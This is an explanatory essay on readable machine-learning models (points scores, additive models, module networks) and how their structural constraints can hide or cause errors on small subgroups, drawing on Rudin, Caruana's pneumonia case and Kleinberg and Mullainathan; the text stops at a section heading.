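# Transparency by design: how readable model structure can hide failures on subgroups of the data

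## Readable models and subgroup errors: the basic terms

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the search for values that make the formula's predictions fit a set of past examples. Most modern models have so many weights, combined in such complicated ways, that nobody can tell by looking at them why one loan application scored higher than another. In a smaller family of readable models, the builders restrict the formula so that each weight stands for an operation a person can follow, such as adding two points for a short credit history. Lenders, hospitals and courts have used these models for decades, partly because staff can check them. But a formula simple enough to read may leave out something that matters only to a small part of the population, which can make its predictions worse for that group while barely changing the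 usual measures of accuracy.

### A score that anyone can add up

The plainest readable model is a risk score, a short list of conditions with points attached. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, trace the idea back to early parole research, which gave each prisoner between 0 and 21 points for criminal history and background. Their own program learns such scores from data. One of them estimates whether a borrower will default:

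| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| No value on file for months since the last credit inquiry | −4 |
| Months since the last credit inquiry is 0, or there is no value on file | +2 |
| Revolving balance is at most 37% of the credit limit | −2 |
| External credit rating is at most 70 | +2 |
| External credit rating is at most 78 | +2 |
| Average age of accounts is at most 60 months | +2 |
| At most 85% of accounts have never been overdue | +2 |

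| Total score | Risk of default |
|---|---|
| −4 | 8.0% |
| −2 | 14.9% |
| 0 | 26.0% |
| 2 | 41.4% |
| 4 | 58.6% |
| 6 | 74.0% |
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 10 | 92.0% |

An applicant might have a rating of 68, accounts that are four years old on average, a balance at 30% of the limit, a last inquiry three months ago and almost no late payments. The rating meets two conditions and adds 4 points, the young accounts add 2 and the low balance subtracts 2. The total is 4 points, which corresponds to a 58.6% risk of default. With a balance at 50% of the limit, the score would be 6 and the risk 74.0%. Every two points double the odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of no default), whatever the starting score. Equivalently, each point adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds.

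A reader can also find oddities. For example, someone with no inquiry date on file meets both of the first two conditions and comes out 2 points better off. A loan officer may or may not find this sensible, but can see it without running the model.

The training program chose these points by searching among scores with a limited number of lines and whole-number points between −5 and 5 for the one with the lowest loss. Loss measures how badly the predictions fit the training examples. The simplest loss is the share of examples the model gets wrong, but Liu and colleagues use one that also penalises confident mistakes more than less confident ones. All the scores the program could have returned make up its hypothesis class. The limits on lines and points are structural constraints, which narrow the class to keep its members readable. No score in this class can make a high balance count differently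 for young and old accounts, because each line adds its points regardless of the others. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one input depends on another.

A black box is a model whose weights can't be read this way. XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, is a common example. To learn why it rejected an applicant, an analyst has to apply a separate method after training, such as fitting a simpler model to the black box's outputs or dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) repeats a warning from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote *FasterRisk*, that such explanations only approximate the model and can mislead. With a points score, "the explanation is the model itself" (Georgantas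 and Richiardi, *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, 2026), so no approximation is needed.

Making the model readable reduced its accuracy somewhat. On home-equity loan records, the points score ranked a random bad case above a random good one 77.6% of the time, against 80.1% for XGBoost. Overall figures like these cannot show whether the 2.5-point loss is spread across all borrowers or concentrated in a few.

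Points are only one way to make a model readable. Additive models instead use a curve for each input and add up the heights; a leading one is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft and described in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). Rule models check conditions in order. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example for recidivism: if a person has no prior crimes and is 30 or over, predict no reoffending; otherwise try the next rule. Some neural networks reduce after training to an equation short enough to write down. Others contain concept and logic layers, which estimate properties that people have named and then derive the answer from them by explicit logical steps. The most recent kind is a language model trained with most of its weights at exactly zero, so that a small set of connected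 units, called a circuit, is enough for a given task and a person can trace it.

### How an average hides a small group

A subgroup is the part of the data that meets certain conditions on the inputs, such as women over 65, or borrowers with new accounts and low balances. It need not be named in advance, but it must be defined by the inputs and not by the model's mistakes. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, explain why with a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. Someone who collects only the other 10% will conclude that it always fails on such pictures. They define a blind spot as a set of images that share a concept a person can recognise and on which the model does much worse than on the rest. A stricter definition also requires that the model fail because it leaves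 out something that matters in that subgroup. High error alone does not establish this, since no model could predict the outcomes in some subgroups from the available inputs.

Worst-group error is the error rate in the subgroup where the model does worst. It depends heavily on which subgroups are considered. If a single person counts as a subgroup, it is 100% for any model that makes one mistake, so auditors set a minimum size. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, an auditing method for face analysis, rank listed combinations of attributes that have enough test images. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead choose the attributes and a minimum share of the population, then estimate the worst average loss over every subpopulation at least that large. In their example, the errors of a model that predicts doses of the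 blood thinner warfarin vary far more across combinations of age and race than a chart of either attribute alone would suggest.

Ordinary accuracy figures miss such groups because of how an average works. With groups that do not overlap and together cover everyone,

overall error = (share of group 1 × error in group 1) + (share of group 2 × error in group 2) + …

Suppose a model errs on 10% of people in every group, and then its error rises to 30% in a group that makes up 4% of the population. The overall error rises by 0.8 points, to 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 30% = 10.8%. In a test on 1,000 people, that is eight more mistakes, a difference that random sampling could easily produce. Even if the model got every member of the group wrong, the overall error would reach only 13.6%.

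### Three causes of high error in a subgroup

A model's errors on a subgroup may come from the data. When the training set has few examples from a group, the model's predictions for that group depend on which examples were included. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, call this part of the group's error "variance" and recommend collecting more examples. Another part, "noise", remains when the recorded inputs carry too little information about the outcome, and then only new measurements help. Labels can also be wrong. Plumb and colleagues deliberately created blind spots by mislabelling the training images that had a chosen combination of features. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate on images without that combination and close to 0% accurate on images with it.

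Scarcity in the training data is probably blamed for more subgroup errors than it causes. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took classifiers already trained on a mixed sample and trained them further on sets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. On skin images, accuracy for one source of pictures was almost 10% lower when the further training included none from that source. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the set contained no older patients or only older patients. The chest X-ray result shows that adding members of a group does not always improve accuracy for that group. It does not show that a group can be left out of training altogether, because the models may have already learned what they needed about older patients from the mixed sample.

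The goal of training is another possible cause. Standard training minimises the average loss, so a change that raises the 4% group's error by 20 points still counts as an improvement if it lowers everyone else's by 0.84 points. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, isolated this effect with photographs of birds. Waterbirds mostly appeared in front of water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images showed one on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy overall and 60.0% in its worst group. They then added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every training image. With that penalty, training for the average gave 21.3% accuracy in the worst group, and training for the worst group gave 84.6%. Both methods used the same data and type of network, and training for the worst group did not lower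 average accuracy (95.7% and 96.6% respectively).

A readable model such as a seven-line risk score is nearly always too simple to fit every training example, so it has to get some of them wrong. Training it to minimise average error favours errors on the rare cases. A large network can fit all its training examples, in which case low average error and low error on rare cases hardly conflict during training, although the network may still fail on new cases.

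Later work has made training for the worst group look like a less complete remedy than it did in 2019. The method requires someone to list the groups, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that it gives no direct control over a group missing from the list. Aslam and colleagues tried it and several other remedies on face classifiers, and none removed the worst gaps consistently across datasets and networks.

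Finally, the hypothesis class may contain no model that works well for the group. Suppose a high card balance is a sign of trouble for most borrowers but of good business for a few shopkeepers who buy stock on credit and repay it monthly. A score with one weight for the balance cannot suit both groups, however many shopkeepers are in the data and whatever the goal of training. The model can also lack a necessary input. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if the initial features of a points score omit a clinically important idea, no adjustment of the points will recover it. Chen and colleagues count a misfit like the shopkeepers' as bias and propose a more flexible model as the remedy. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, treats limited models as a separate source of disparity that persists even with unlimited clean data.

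All three causes can produce a high error rate in one group, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by error rate alone. Bias, as Chen and colleagues define it, does not fully separate them either, because a flexible model trained for the wrong goal can also settle on wrong predictions for the group. An auditor can distinguish the causes by changing one thing at a time, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the goal. To test the structure, the auditor would keep the data and the goal the same and loosen the constraint.

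### Black boxes have blind spots too

Most of the failures above occurred in ordinary neural networks with no readability constraint, and they still occur. Aslam and colleagues found gaps of up to 26.43 points between overall and worst-group accuracy in two standard networks that classify faces by gender. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. It was 87% accurate overall, and between 80% and 95% accurate in groups defined by patient records. When a clustering program formed the groups instead, accuracy in one of them was 61%, and the network had flagged nearly every patient in that group, sick or healthy. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the clustering used the network's own predictions, and the group's members mainly had a high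 score in common.

A gap between subgroups in a readable model's results does not prove that readability caused it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an explainable boosting machine, which is a readable model, and XGBoost on the same survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. At a single cut-off, the readable model found 89.0% of the men and 75.4% of the women who had had one. Averaged over five runs, the gap between men and women was 12.8 percentage points for the readable model and 12.7 for XGBoost.

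The readable structure neither created nor prevented the gap, but it helped show where the gap came from. Sex entered the model partly through its interactions with age, general health and smoking. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, and a further adjustment for each sex reduced it to 1.0. For XGBoost, separate cut-offs for men and women reduced the gap to 1.1 points without anyone reading the model's weights. However, sex was a recorded input that the researchers already knew to check, and women are a large group. The result doesn't show how the two models would compare on a group that made up 4% of respondents and that nobody had thought to check.

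## Why a model readable from its weights is easier to inspect

A points score computes its prediction from the same points a person reads, so a person can see exactly how the prediction was made. Someone who finds a prediction strange can trace it to particular lines of the score. Because the lines are added together, a person can also change one line and know how every applicant's score will move. For example, the loan score in the previous section favours applicants with no inquiry date on file, and a lender who sees no reason for this can rewrite the two lines responsible. With a black box, the lender would first have to discover the pattern through a post-hoc explanation, which may be wrong, then retrain the model and check whether the pattern had gone.

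### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin used this reasoning to argue against relying on post-hoc explanations for decisions in which people can lose their freedom or health. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it would be an equivalent model, and the black box would be unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and those mismatches may not be spread evenly across the population. An explanation fitted for overall agreement can therefore fail on a small group, just as a model fitted for overall accuracy can.

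Even an explanation that reproduces a model's predictions may get the reasons for them wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data. If COMPAS uses age and criminal history in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model allowed, race could appear to matter even if COMPAS does not use it. She does not claim to know that this happened, and outsiders cannot check because the formula is secret.

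Other explanations, such as saliency maps, leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer, but it doesn't show how the classifier uses them. Rudin shows two such maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

Rudin also describes practical problems with COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. If the model were readable, a judge could see this omission and allow for it. These problems come partly from secrecy and length rather than mathematical complexity. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it.

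### Objections to Rudin's case

Rudin rejects the most common objection to readable models, that they must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm.

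Her explanation is that limited data usually leaves many models almost equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that, if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model.

In practice, though, builders who try to make a readable model sometimes end up with one that ranks cases less accurately than an opaque model. The loan score in the previous section ranked cases correctly 2.5 percentage points less often than XGBoost. *A Machine Learning–Derived Risk Scorecard for Pneumonia Hospitalization in Japanese Old‐Old Adults* reports a gap of 3.7 points on the same measure (78.6% against 82.3%) between a points score and a combination of several opaque models, although the score's predicted risks matched the actual rates slightly better. Neither result refutes Rudin, who claims only that the loss is not inevitable, and a better readable model might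 exist for both tasks.

A more serious problem for subgroups is that the Rashomon argument concerns overall accuracy. As Rudin says, models in the set can make different predictions. Two equally accurate models can therefore make their mistakes on different people, and the readable one may be worse for a small group. Her main policy proposal would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. If regulators compared only overall accuracy, a readable model could count as equally accurate despite being much less accurate for one group.

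Rudin argues that a readable model can find the same subtle patterns as a black box if its builder makes it flexible enough. This is her reply to another defense of black boxes, that they find patterns people would miss. She admits that building such a readable model is difficult, because finding the best small model is a hard computational problem and choosing good inputs takes expert time. But she considers a flawed decision about someone's health or liberty worse than that extra work.

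Some companies defend keeping their models secret by arguing that people would game a published formula. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score has also become a better borrower. She has no technical answer to the profit companies would lose by publishing their models, so she turns to regulation.

### The asthma error in a pneumonia model

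The best-known example of a readable model exposing a dangerous fault began with a mid-1990s research project. It tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived in 86% of comparisons, against 77% for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Yet the researchers decided not to try the networks on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later described why.

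A program that learned rules from patient records produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others in those records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. But a hospital that used the rule to choose whom to admit would have turned away people who badly needed that care. Testing the program on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the error, because those with asthma had usually received intensive care too.

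The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, but they worried more about patterns they did not know of. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might treat pregnancy as protective, and nobody would notice. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

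Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They trained an additive model with a curve for each input and ten terms for pairs of interacting inputs. It ranked patients correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees.

The asthma term again lowered the risk. A doctor could delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The training method shifts every term so that it averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change the model's average score.

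The other curves revealed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the team now believes that the 1990s neural network had learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody had known, because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape for a different reason. The records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled them had treated every rate in that range as normal and entered it as 0.

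This case is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal a failure that accuracy figures hide. However, the asthma error came from how hospitals had treated patients, and every kind of model the researchers could read had learned it. The case therefore does not show how much harm a readable structure can itself cause.

Readers also need enough medical knowledge to recognize when a curve is wrong. A later section describes tests of whether auditors notice faults that researchers have planted. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the curves as causal. Their age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86, which might reflect retirement, changes in treatment or an accident of the data.

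Repairing a model by hand also has limits. Wheezing was another input to the pneumonia model, so deleting the asthma term might leave part of the pattern in place. Deleting every term for sex from the heart-attack model described earlier likewise left a gap between men and women. Most asthma patients in the records had received intensive care, so the data are not enough to determine how high a redrawn curve should be.

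### A network with visible intermediate steps

An image has no input called "asthma" for which anyone could draw a curve. It consists of thousands of pixels, none of which means much alone. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, therefore made the intermediate steps of a neural network visible. Their network answers questions about computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Given a question about the colour of the cube to the right of the large metal sphere, a separate program turns the words into a chain of modules, which are small networks with one task each:

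1. Find the large objects.
2. Among these, find the metal ones.
3. Among these, find the spheres.
4. Mark the area to the right.
5. Find the cubes in that area.
6. Identify the colour.

Each of the first five modules produces an attention mask, a grid over the picture with a number between 0 and 1 in each cell. People can view the mask as a heat map of the areas the module selected. The next module has to use this mask, so the mask is part of the calculation and not a separate explanation of it. The colour module produces a long list of numbers that nobody can view in this way, and the weights inside the modules are as hard to interpret as those of any other neural network. The network is therefore readable in a looser sense than a points score, since people can follow its intermediate results but not its parameters.

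Mascharka and colleagues made two changes after looking at the masks. They noticed faint patches on the empty background and added a penalty on mask values to remove them. They also saw that a 14 by 14 grid blurred neighbouring objects together, so they replaced it with a 28 by 28 grid. They measured the effect using precision (how often the masks fell on the right objects) and recall (how many of the right objects the masks covered).

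| Version | Correct answers | Mask precision | Mask recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| With the penalty | 98.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With the penalty and the finer grid | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The final accuracy of 99.1% was the highest reported on these questions at the time. The improvement came with the finer grid. The penalty made the masks much easier to interpret but did not improve accuracy.

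Another experiment tested combinations of colour and shape that were missing from training. In the training pictures, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. In a second set of pictures, the researchers swapped the two groups of colours. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%. The network's success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.22 for identifying shapes, but only from 0.91 to 0.84 for colours. The masks showed the same fault. When asked for cubes, the network missed a cyan cube and partly marked a brown cylinder, but it found brown objects whatever their shape.

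Here the visible steps made it possible to trace the subgroup failure to the network having tied shape to colour, but not colour to shape. They did not prevent the failure, and an earlier network with less readable modules did about as badly on the swapped colours (73.7%). Further training on 3,000 pictures with the new combinations raised the readable network's accuracy on them to 96.3%, while its accuracy on the original combinations fell only from 98.8% to 96.9%. Similar training had reduced the earlier network's accuracy on the original combinations from 96.6% to 76.1%. But the researchers found the fault only because they had pictures of cyan cubes to test, as the masks for the training pictures gave no sign of it.

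### Defining "readable" precisely

"Readable" means different things in these examples. A seven-line score is readable as a whole. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A person can read each term, but hardly all of them, so for each of three patients, the researchers showed the six terms that added most to that patient's risk. Rudin thinks no single definition can cover every field.

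Two papers from overlapping teams try to define interpretability in a way that researchers can test. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) start from the common idea that a model is interpretable if a person can predict its output. They argue that predictability is necessary but not enough, because someone can predict the outputs correctly without understanding how the model produces them. Checking every possible input is also impractical, since there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels.

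They propose to define interpretability through symmetries, which are changes that leave some property of a model the same. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, develop this into three requirements for a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time:

- The model must mean the same by each concept as the user. If a change makes an object rounder in the user's judgement, the model's score for "round" must rise.
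- The prediction must depend on the concepts alone. If turning an apple upside down changes none of its concept scores, the prediction must stay the same.
- The rule that combines the concepts must be one the user can follow. For a user who understands only straight-line relationships, the prediction at a concept value *c* must equal the average of the predictions at *c* − *δ* and *c* + *δ*, for any distance *δ*. The function *c* passes this test. The function *c*² fails, because the average is *c*² + *δ*².

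Even linear models and decision trees fall short of this standard, because reading them relies on the user being right about what the inputs mean. That objection is clearly right for pixels. It seems weaker for a table of loan records, but it can apply to tables too. In the pneumonia data, a patient with a recorded heart rate of 0 had a heart that was beating normally.

A builder can impose these requirements by adding a penalty to the loss, or by choosing an architecture that cannot break them. The Standard Interpretable Model paper compares both methods with an ordinary neural network on small artificial datasets. In one test, the models had to reproduce a person's scores for a concept. The ordinary network came closest to the scores on average but put the most pairs of objects in the wrong order. The model trained with the penalty made fewer of these errors, and the model with the constrained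 architecture made the fewest.

In another test, the researchers applied the penalty at a single input point. After about 1,000 passes through the training data, the prediction near that point depended almost entirely on the concept, but elsewhere it still used other information. The architecture prevented the prediction from using other information anywhere, because the part that made it received only the concept. An advantage of a penalty is that builders can adjust it, and in a third test, increasing its weight gradually straightened a curved relationship.

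The single-point test favours the architecture, since there was little reason to expect a penalty applied at one point to work at others. The guarantee is also weaker for the meaning of concepts, where the accompanying proof covers only pairs of training examples. The general difference still matters for subgroups, because a penalty acts on the training data and a rare group supplies little of it. A model might therefore match its readable description for most people but not for that group. These experiments did not measure errors by subgroup.

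The paper also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Its evidence comes from small language models trained on simple stories. One model predicted the next word using only 623 named concepts. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a second part that could use whatever the concepts missed closed most of the gap. The best design trains the readable part separately, so it still works when the other part is switched off. But when both are running, much of the accuracy comes from the unreadable part. If a small group depends on something outside the 623 concepts, the unreadable part has to handle it.

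### Making language models readable only at checkpoints

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) argues that large language models should not be fully readable. These models represent concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number of concepts that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Full readability would greatly reduce what the model can represent, because each concept would need a direction that overlaps with no other, and there can be only as many of these as there are dimensions.

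Yang instead proposes checkpoints at several places in the calculation. Each must hold a value that people can understand without a separate tool, and later steps must depend on that value, so that changing it changes the result. Yang calls this property generative interpretability. In an automated customer-service system, for example, one checkpoint could hold a refund amount, which a reviewer could correct before the system paid it.

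Yang thinks reading a language model's written reasoning is not an adequate substitute, because that text may not reflect the calculation behind the answer. The Standard Interpretable Model paper offers some support for this. It scores a model from 0, if its predictions depend only on the information in the written reasoning, to 1, if they depend on none of it. The language model Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8.

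Yang also thinks one checkpoint is too few, because an inspector cannot tell from it which step caused an error. A checkpoint can also be too large to inspect. Steerling-8B, a language model built on about 33,000 named concepts, relied almost entirely on some 500 of them when predicting the next word. Restricting it to 16 concepts made its predictions worse.

Yang's paper is a proposal without experiments, and Yang acknowledges that nobody has a set of checkpoint concepts broad enough for a general-purpose language model. The network that answers questions about shapes suggests what checkpoints can offer, because its masks are visible but the modules between them are not. A mask can show that the network has missed a cyan cube only after someone supplies a picture of one. With a points score, an auditor can work out how the model would treat an unusual applicant before any such person applies.

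## Why a structural constraint can cost one subgroup more than others

Ignoring some differences between people can make a model readable. A short decision tree, for example, checks only a few facts about each applicant and gives the same score to everyone who matches on them. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) analyzed how this averaging affects a group that is already worse off.

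### Simple functions and disadvantaged groups

In their framework, an institution ranks applicants and admits them from the top until it runs out of places. Each applicant has certain features and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The features alone determine an applicant's true value to the institution, so two people with the same features have the same value whichever group they belong to. Members of D are less likely to have the features that go with high value. More exactly, if people with features *x* have a higher value than people with features *x*′, then the ratio of A members to D members is higher among those with *x*.

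A simple function sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, the true average value of the people in it. To count as a simplification, the function must put people with different values together in at least one cell. Decision trees and models that drop some of the features have this form.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a ranking by its efficiency, which is the average true value of the people admitted, and its equity, which is the share of them who come from group D. They prove two things:

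- For every simple function, some more complex ranking is at least as good on both measures however many places there are, and better on both for some number of places.
- If a simple function ignores group membership, adding it raises efficiency and lowers equity. With all the features available, group membership would not have improved efficiency at all.

Simplification therefore gives an institution that cares only about efficiency a reason to hold membership of group D against people.

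### A worked example

Suppose a college has 200 applicants and 50 places, and that these invented figures describe the applicants:

| Grades | Essay | True value | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Weak | Strong | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Weak | Weak | 10 | 10 | 50 |

To keep its ranking simple, the college stops reading essays. This merges the first two rows into one cell of 100 people with an average value of 70, and the last two into a cell with an average of 22. The college now picks 50 of the 100 applicants with strong grades at random. The table compares this with three other rankings:

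| Ranking | Average value of the 50 admitted | Expected number from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 70.0 | 15 |
| Grades only, after first admitting D members with strong grades and essays | 72.2 | 18.9 |
| Grades and group membership | 72.9 | 0 |
| Grades and essays | 90.0 | 10 |

Admitting the ten strongest members of D first improves both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the same idea in their proof. They find D members who are worth more than their cell's average, or A members who are worth less, and move them into a separate cell.

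The third ranking shows why a college has an incentive to discriminate. Among applicants with strong grades, members of group A average 72.9 and members of group D average 63.3, because fewer D members wrote strong essays. A college that cannot see the essays can use group membership to guess how strong they are. If it does, it fills every place from group A.

The last ranking is the most accurate, yet it admits fewer D members than grades alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example of the same effect. Their theorem therefore does not guarantee that replacing a simple model with an accurate black box will help the disadvantaged group. The ranking that improves on both measures may have to use group membership in D's favour, which the law may forbid. It may also have to treat identical applicants differently at random, and they describe a case in which only random treatment works.

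Equity in this sense also differs from a low error rate. The grades-only ranking gives a score of 70 to all 30 members of group D who have strong grades, although their true average is 63.3. It overrates them on average but underrates the ten best by 20 points each. An auditor who compared only average scores with average outcomes would conclude that the model favours group D.

A tighter limit on features can even lead a model to use group membership instead of the features that matter. Suppose applicants are qualified if they pass at least two of three tests, and that members of group A pass each test 90% of the time and members of group D 10%. If a model may use only one input, 91.0% of the people it chooses will be qualified if it chooses those who passed a particular test, compared with 97.2% if it chooses members of A.

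Something similar may happen when people make the decisions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, and one interpretation is that employers began to use race to guess whether applicants had a record.

### Which real models meet the assumptions

Decision trees fit the definition of a simple function. A more general version of the theorem covers any grouping that keeps A and D members with the same features together, including rule lists that ignore group membership. Points scores differ because the risk assigned to a total need not equal the true average among people with that total. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave such linear models as an open question. If a lender replaced the predicted risk for each total with the true default rate, each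 total would become a cell and the general version could apply.

The theorem also assumes the institution knows the true averages. In practice it has to estimate them, and a more complex model has fewer people in each cell. A ranking that would improve both efficiency and equity if the averages were known could worsen both when a program learns it from a few hundred records.

The assumption about disadvantage also requires more than a lower average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with an example in which group A has an average value of 0.182 and group D has 0.174. More A members have the most important feature, but more D members have a second, less important one. If a model drops the second feature, D members have the higher average both among people with the first feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). Adding group membership to the model would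 then help group D. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses when they are divided by a third factor.

Many subgroups are unlikely to meet the condition at every level of value. The shopkeepers described earlier, for example, are unusual borrowers but not necessarily worse ones. A high card balance is a sign of good business for them, so it also means something different than it does for other borrowers, which breaks the assumption that people with the same features have the same value.

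*SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that a later paper extended the improvement result to models that give yes-or-no answers. It also describes an experiment that varied the number of features available to a classifier. The effect on gaps between groups depended mainly on the correlations among group membership, the other features and the outcome. Simplifying a real model may therefore widen a gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged.

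### A minimum error that more data cannot remove

The limited-models theorem in *No-Free-Fairness* covers any hypothesis class, any non-negative loss, such as the error rate, and any subgroup. It does not require either group to be disadvantaged. Let *p* be the subgroup's share of the population, and let *m* be the lowest loss on the subgroup that any model in the class can reach, even a model that does badly on everyone else. The theorem applies when *m* is above zero.

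For any model in the class, let *e* be its error on the subgroup and *r* the error on everyone else divided by *e*. Then

overall error ≥ *r* × *m*, if *r* is at most 1

overall error ≥ (1 − *p*) × *r* × *m*, if *r* is greater than 1.

The proof starts from the overall error, which is *pe* + (1 − *p*)*re*. If *r* is at most 1, then *pe* is at least *pre*, so the sum is at least *re*. If *r* is greater than 1, dropping the first term shows that the sum is at least (1 − *p*)*re*. In both cases *e* is at least *m*.

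Suppose that in a subgroup of 4% of borrowers, people default exactly when they have either a high balance or new accounts, but not both, and that the four combinations are equally common. A points score has one line for each condition. For the score to be right about the whole subgroup, each condition alone must push the total over the cut-off for predicting default. Both together then push it further over, so the score wrongly predicts default for borrowers who have both. It can be right about at most three of the four combinations, so *m* is 25%.

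If the score errs on 10% of other borrowers, its overall error is at least 0.04 × 25% + 0.96 × 10% = 10.6%. If a regulator required equal error rates, *r* would be 1 and the overall error would be at least 25%. Within this class, the lender could comply only by making worse predictions for the other 96% of borrowers.

Collecting more records would not help, because the score would still have to get one of the four combinations wrong. Giving these borrowers more weight in training could lower their error from 50% to 25%, but no further. Adding a third line for borrowers who meet both conditions would remove that limit, though it would make the score slightly longer.

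The inequality is little more than arithmetic. The important question is whether the constraint is what makes *m* greater than zero. In most real tasks, some outcomes can't be predicted from the available inputs, so *m* would be above zero for any class of models. Than proves the same inequality for unrestricted models, using the error of the best possible model. The part of *m* due to readability is the amount by which *m* exceeds the lowest error any function of the same inputs could reach. Than does not measure this amount for real models and leaves its size as an open question.

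The theorem can also miss a harmful constraint, because *m* depends only on the subgroup. A score that subtracts points for a high balance might predict perfectly for the shopkeepers, making *m* zero, but it would be wrong about most other borrowers.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, call this situation feature conflict. They calculate its effect on error rates in a case with two cues, one that is reliable for everyone and another that is twice as strong but points to the wrong class for a minority. With a separate classifier for each group, the error rate is 1.3% in both. A single classifier does best for its worse-off group by ignoring the stronger cue, but its error rate is then 15.9%. Sharing a classifier does not raise the worse-off group's error rate if the best classifier for the harder group also works well for the easier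 one.

### Searching among equally accurate readable models

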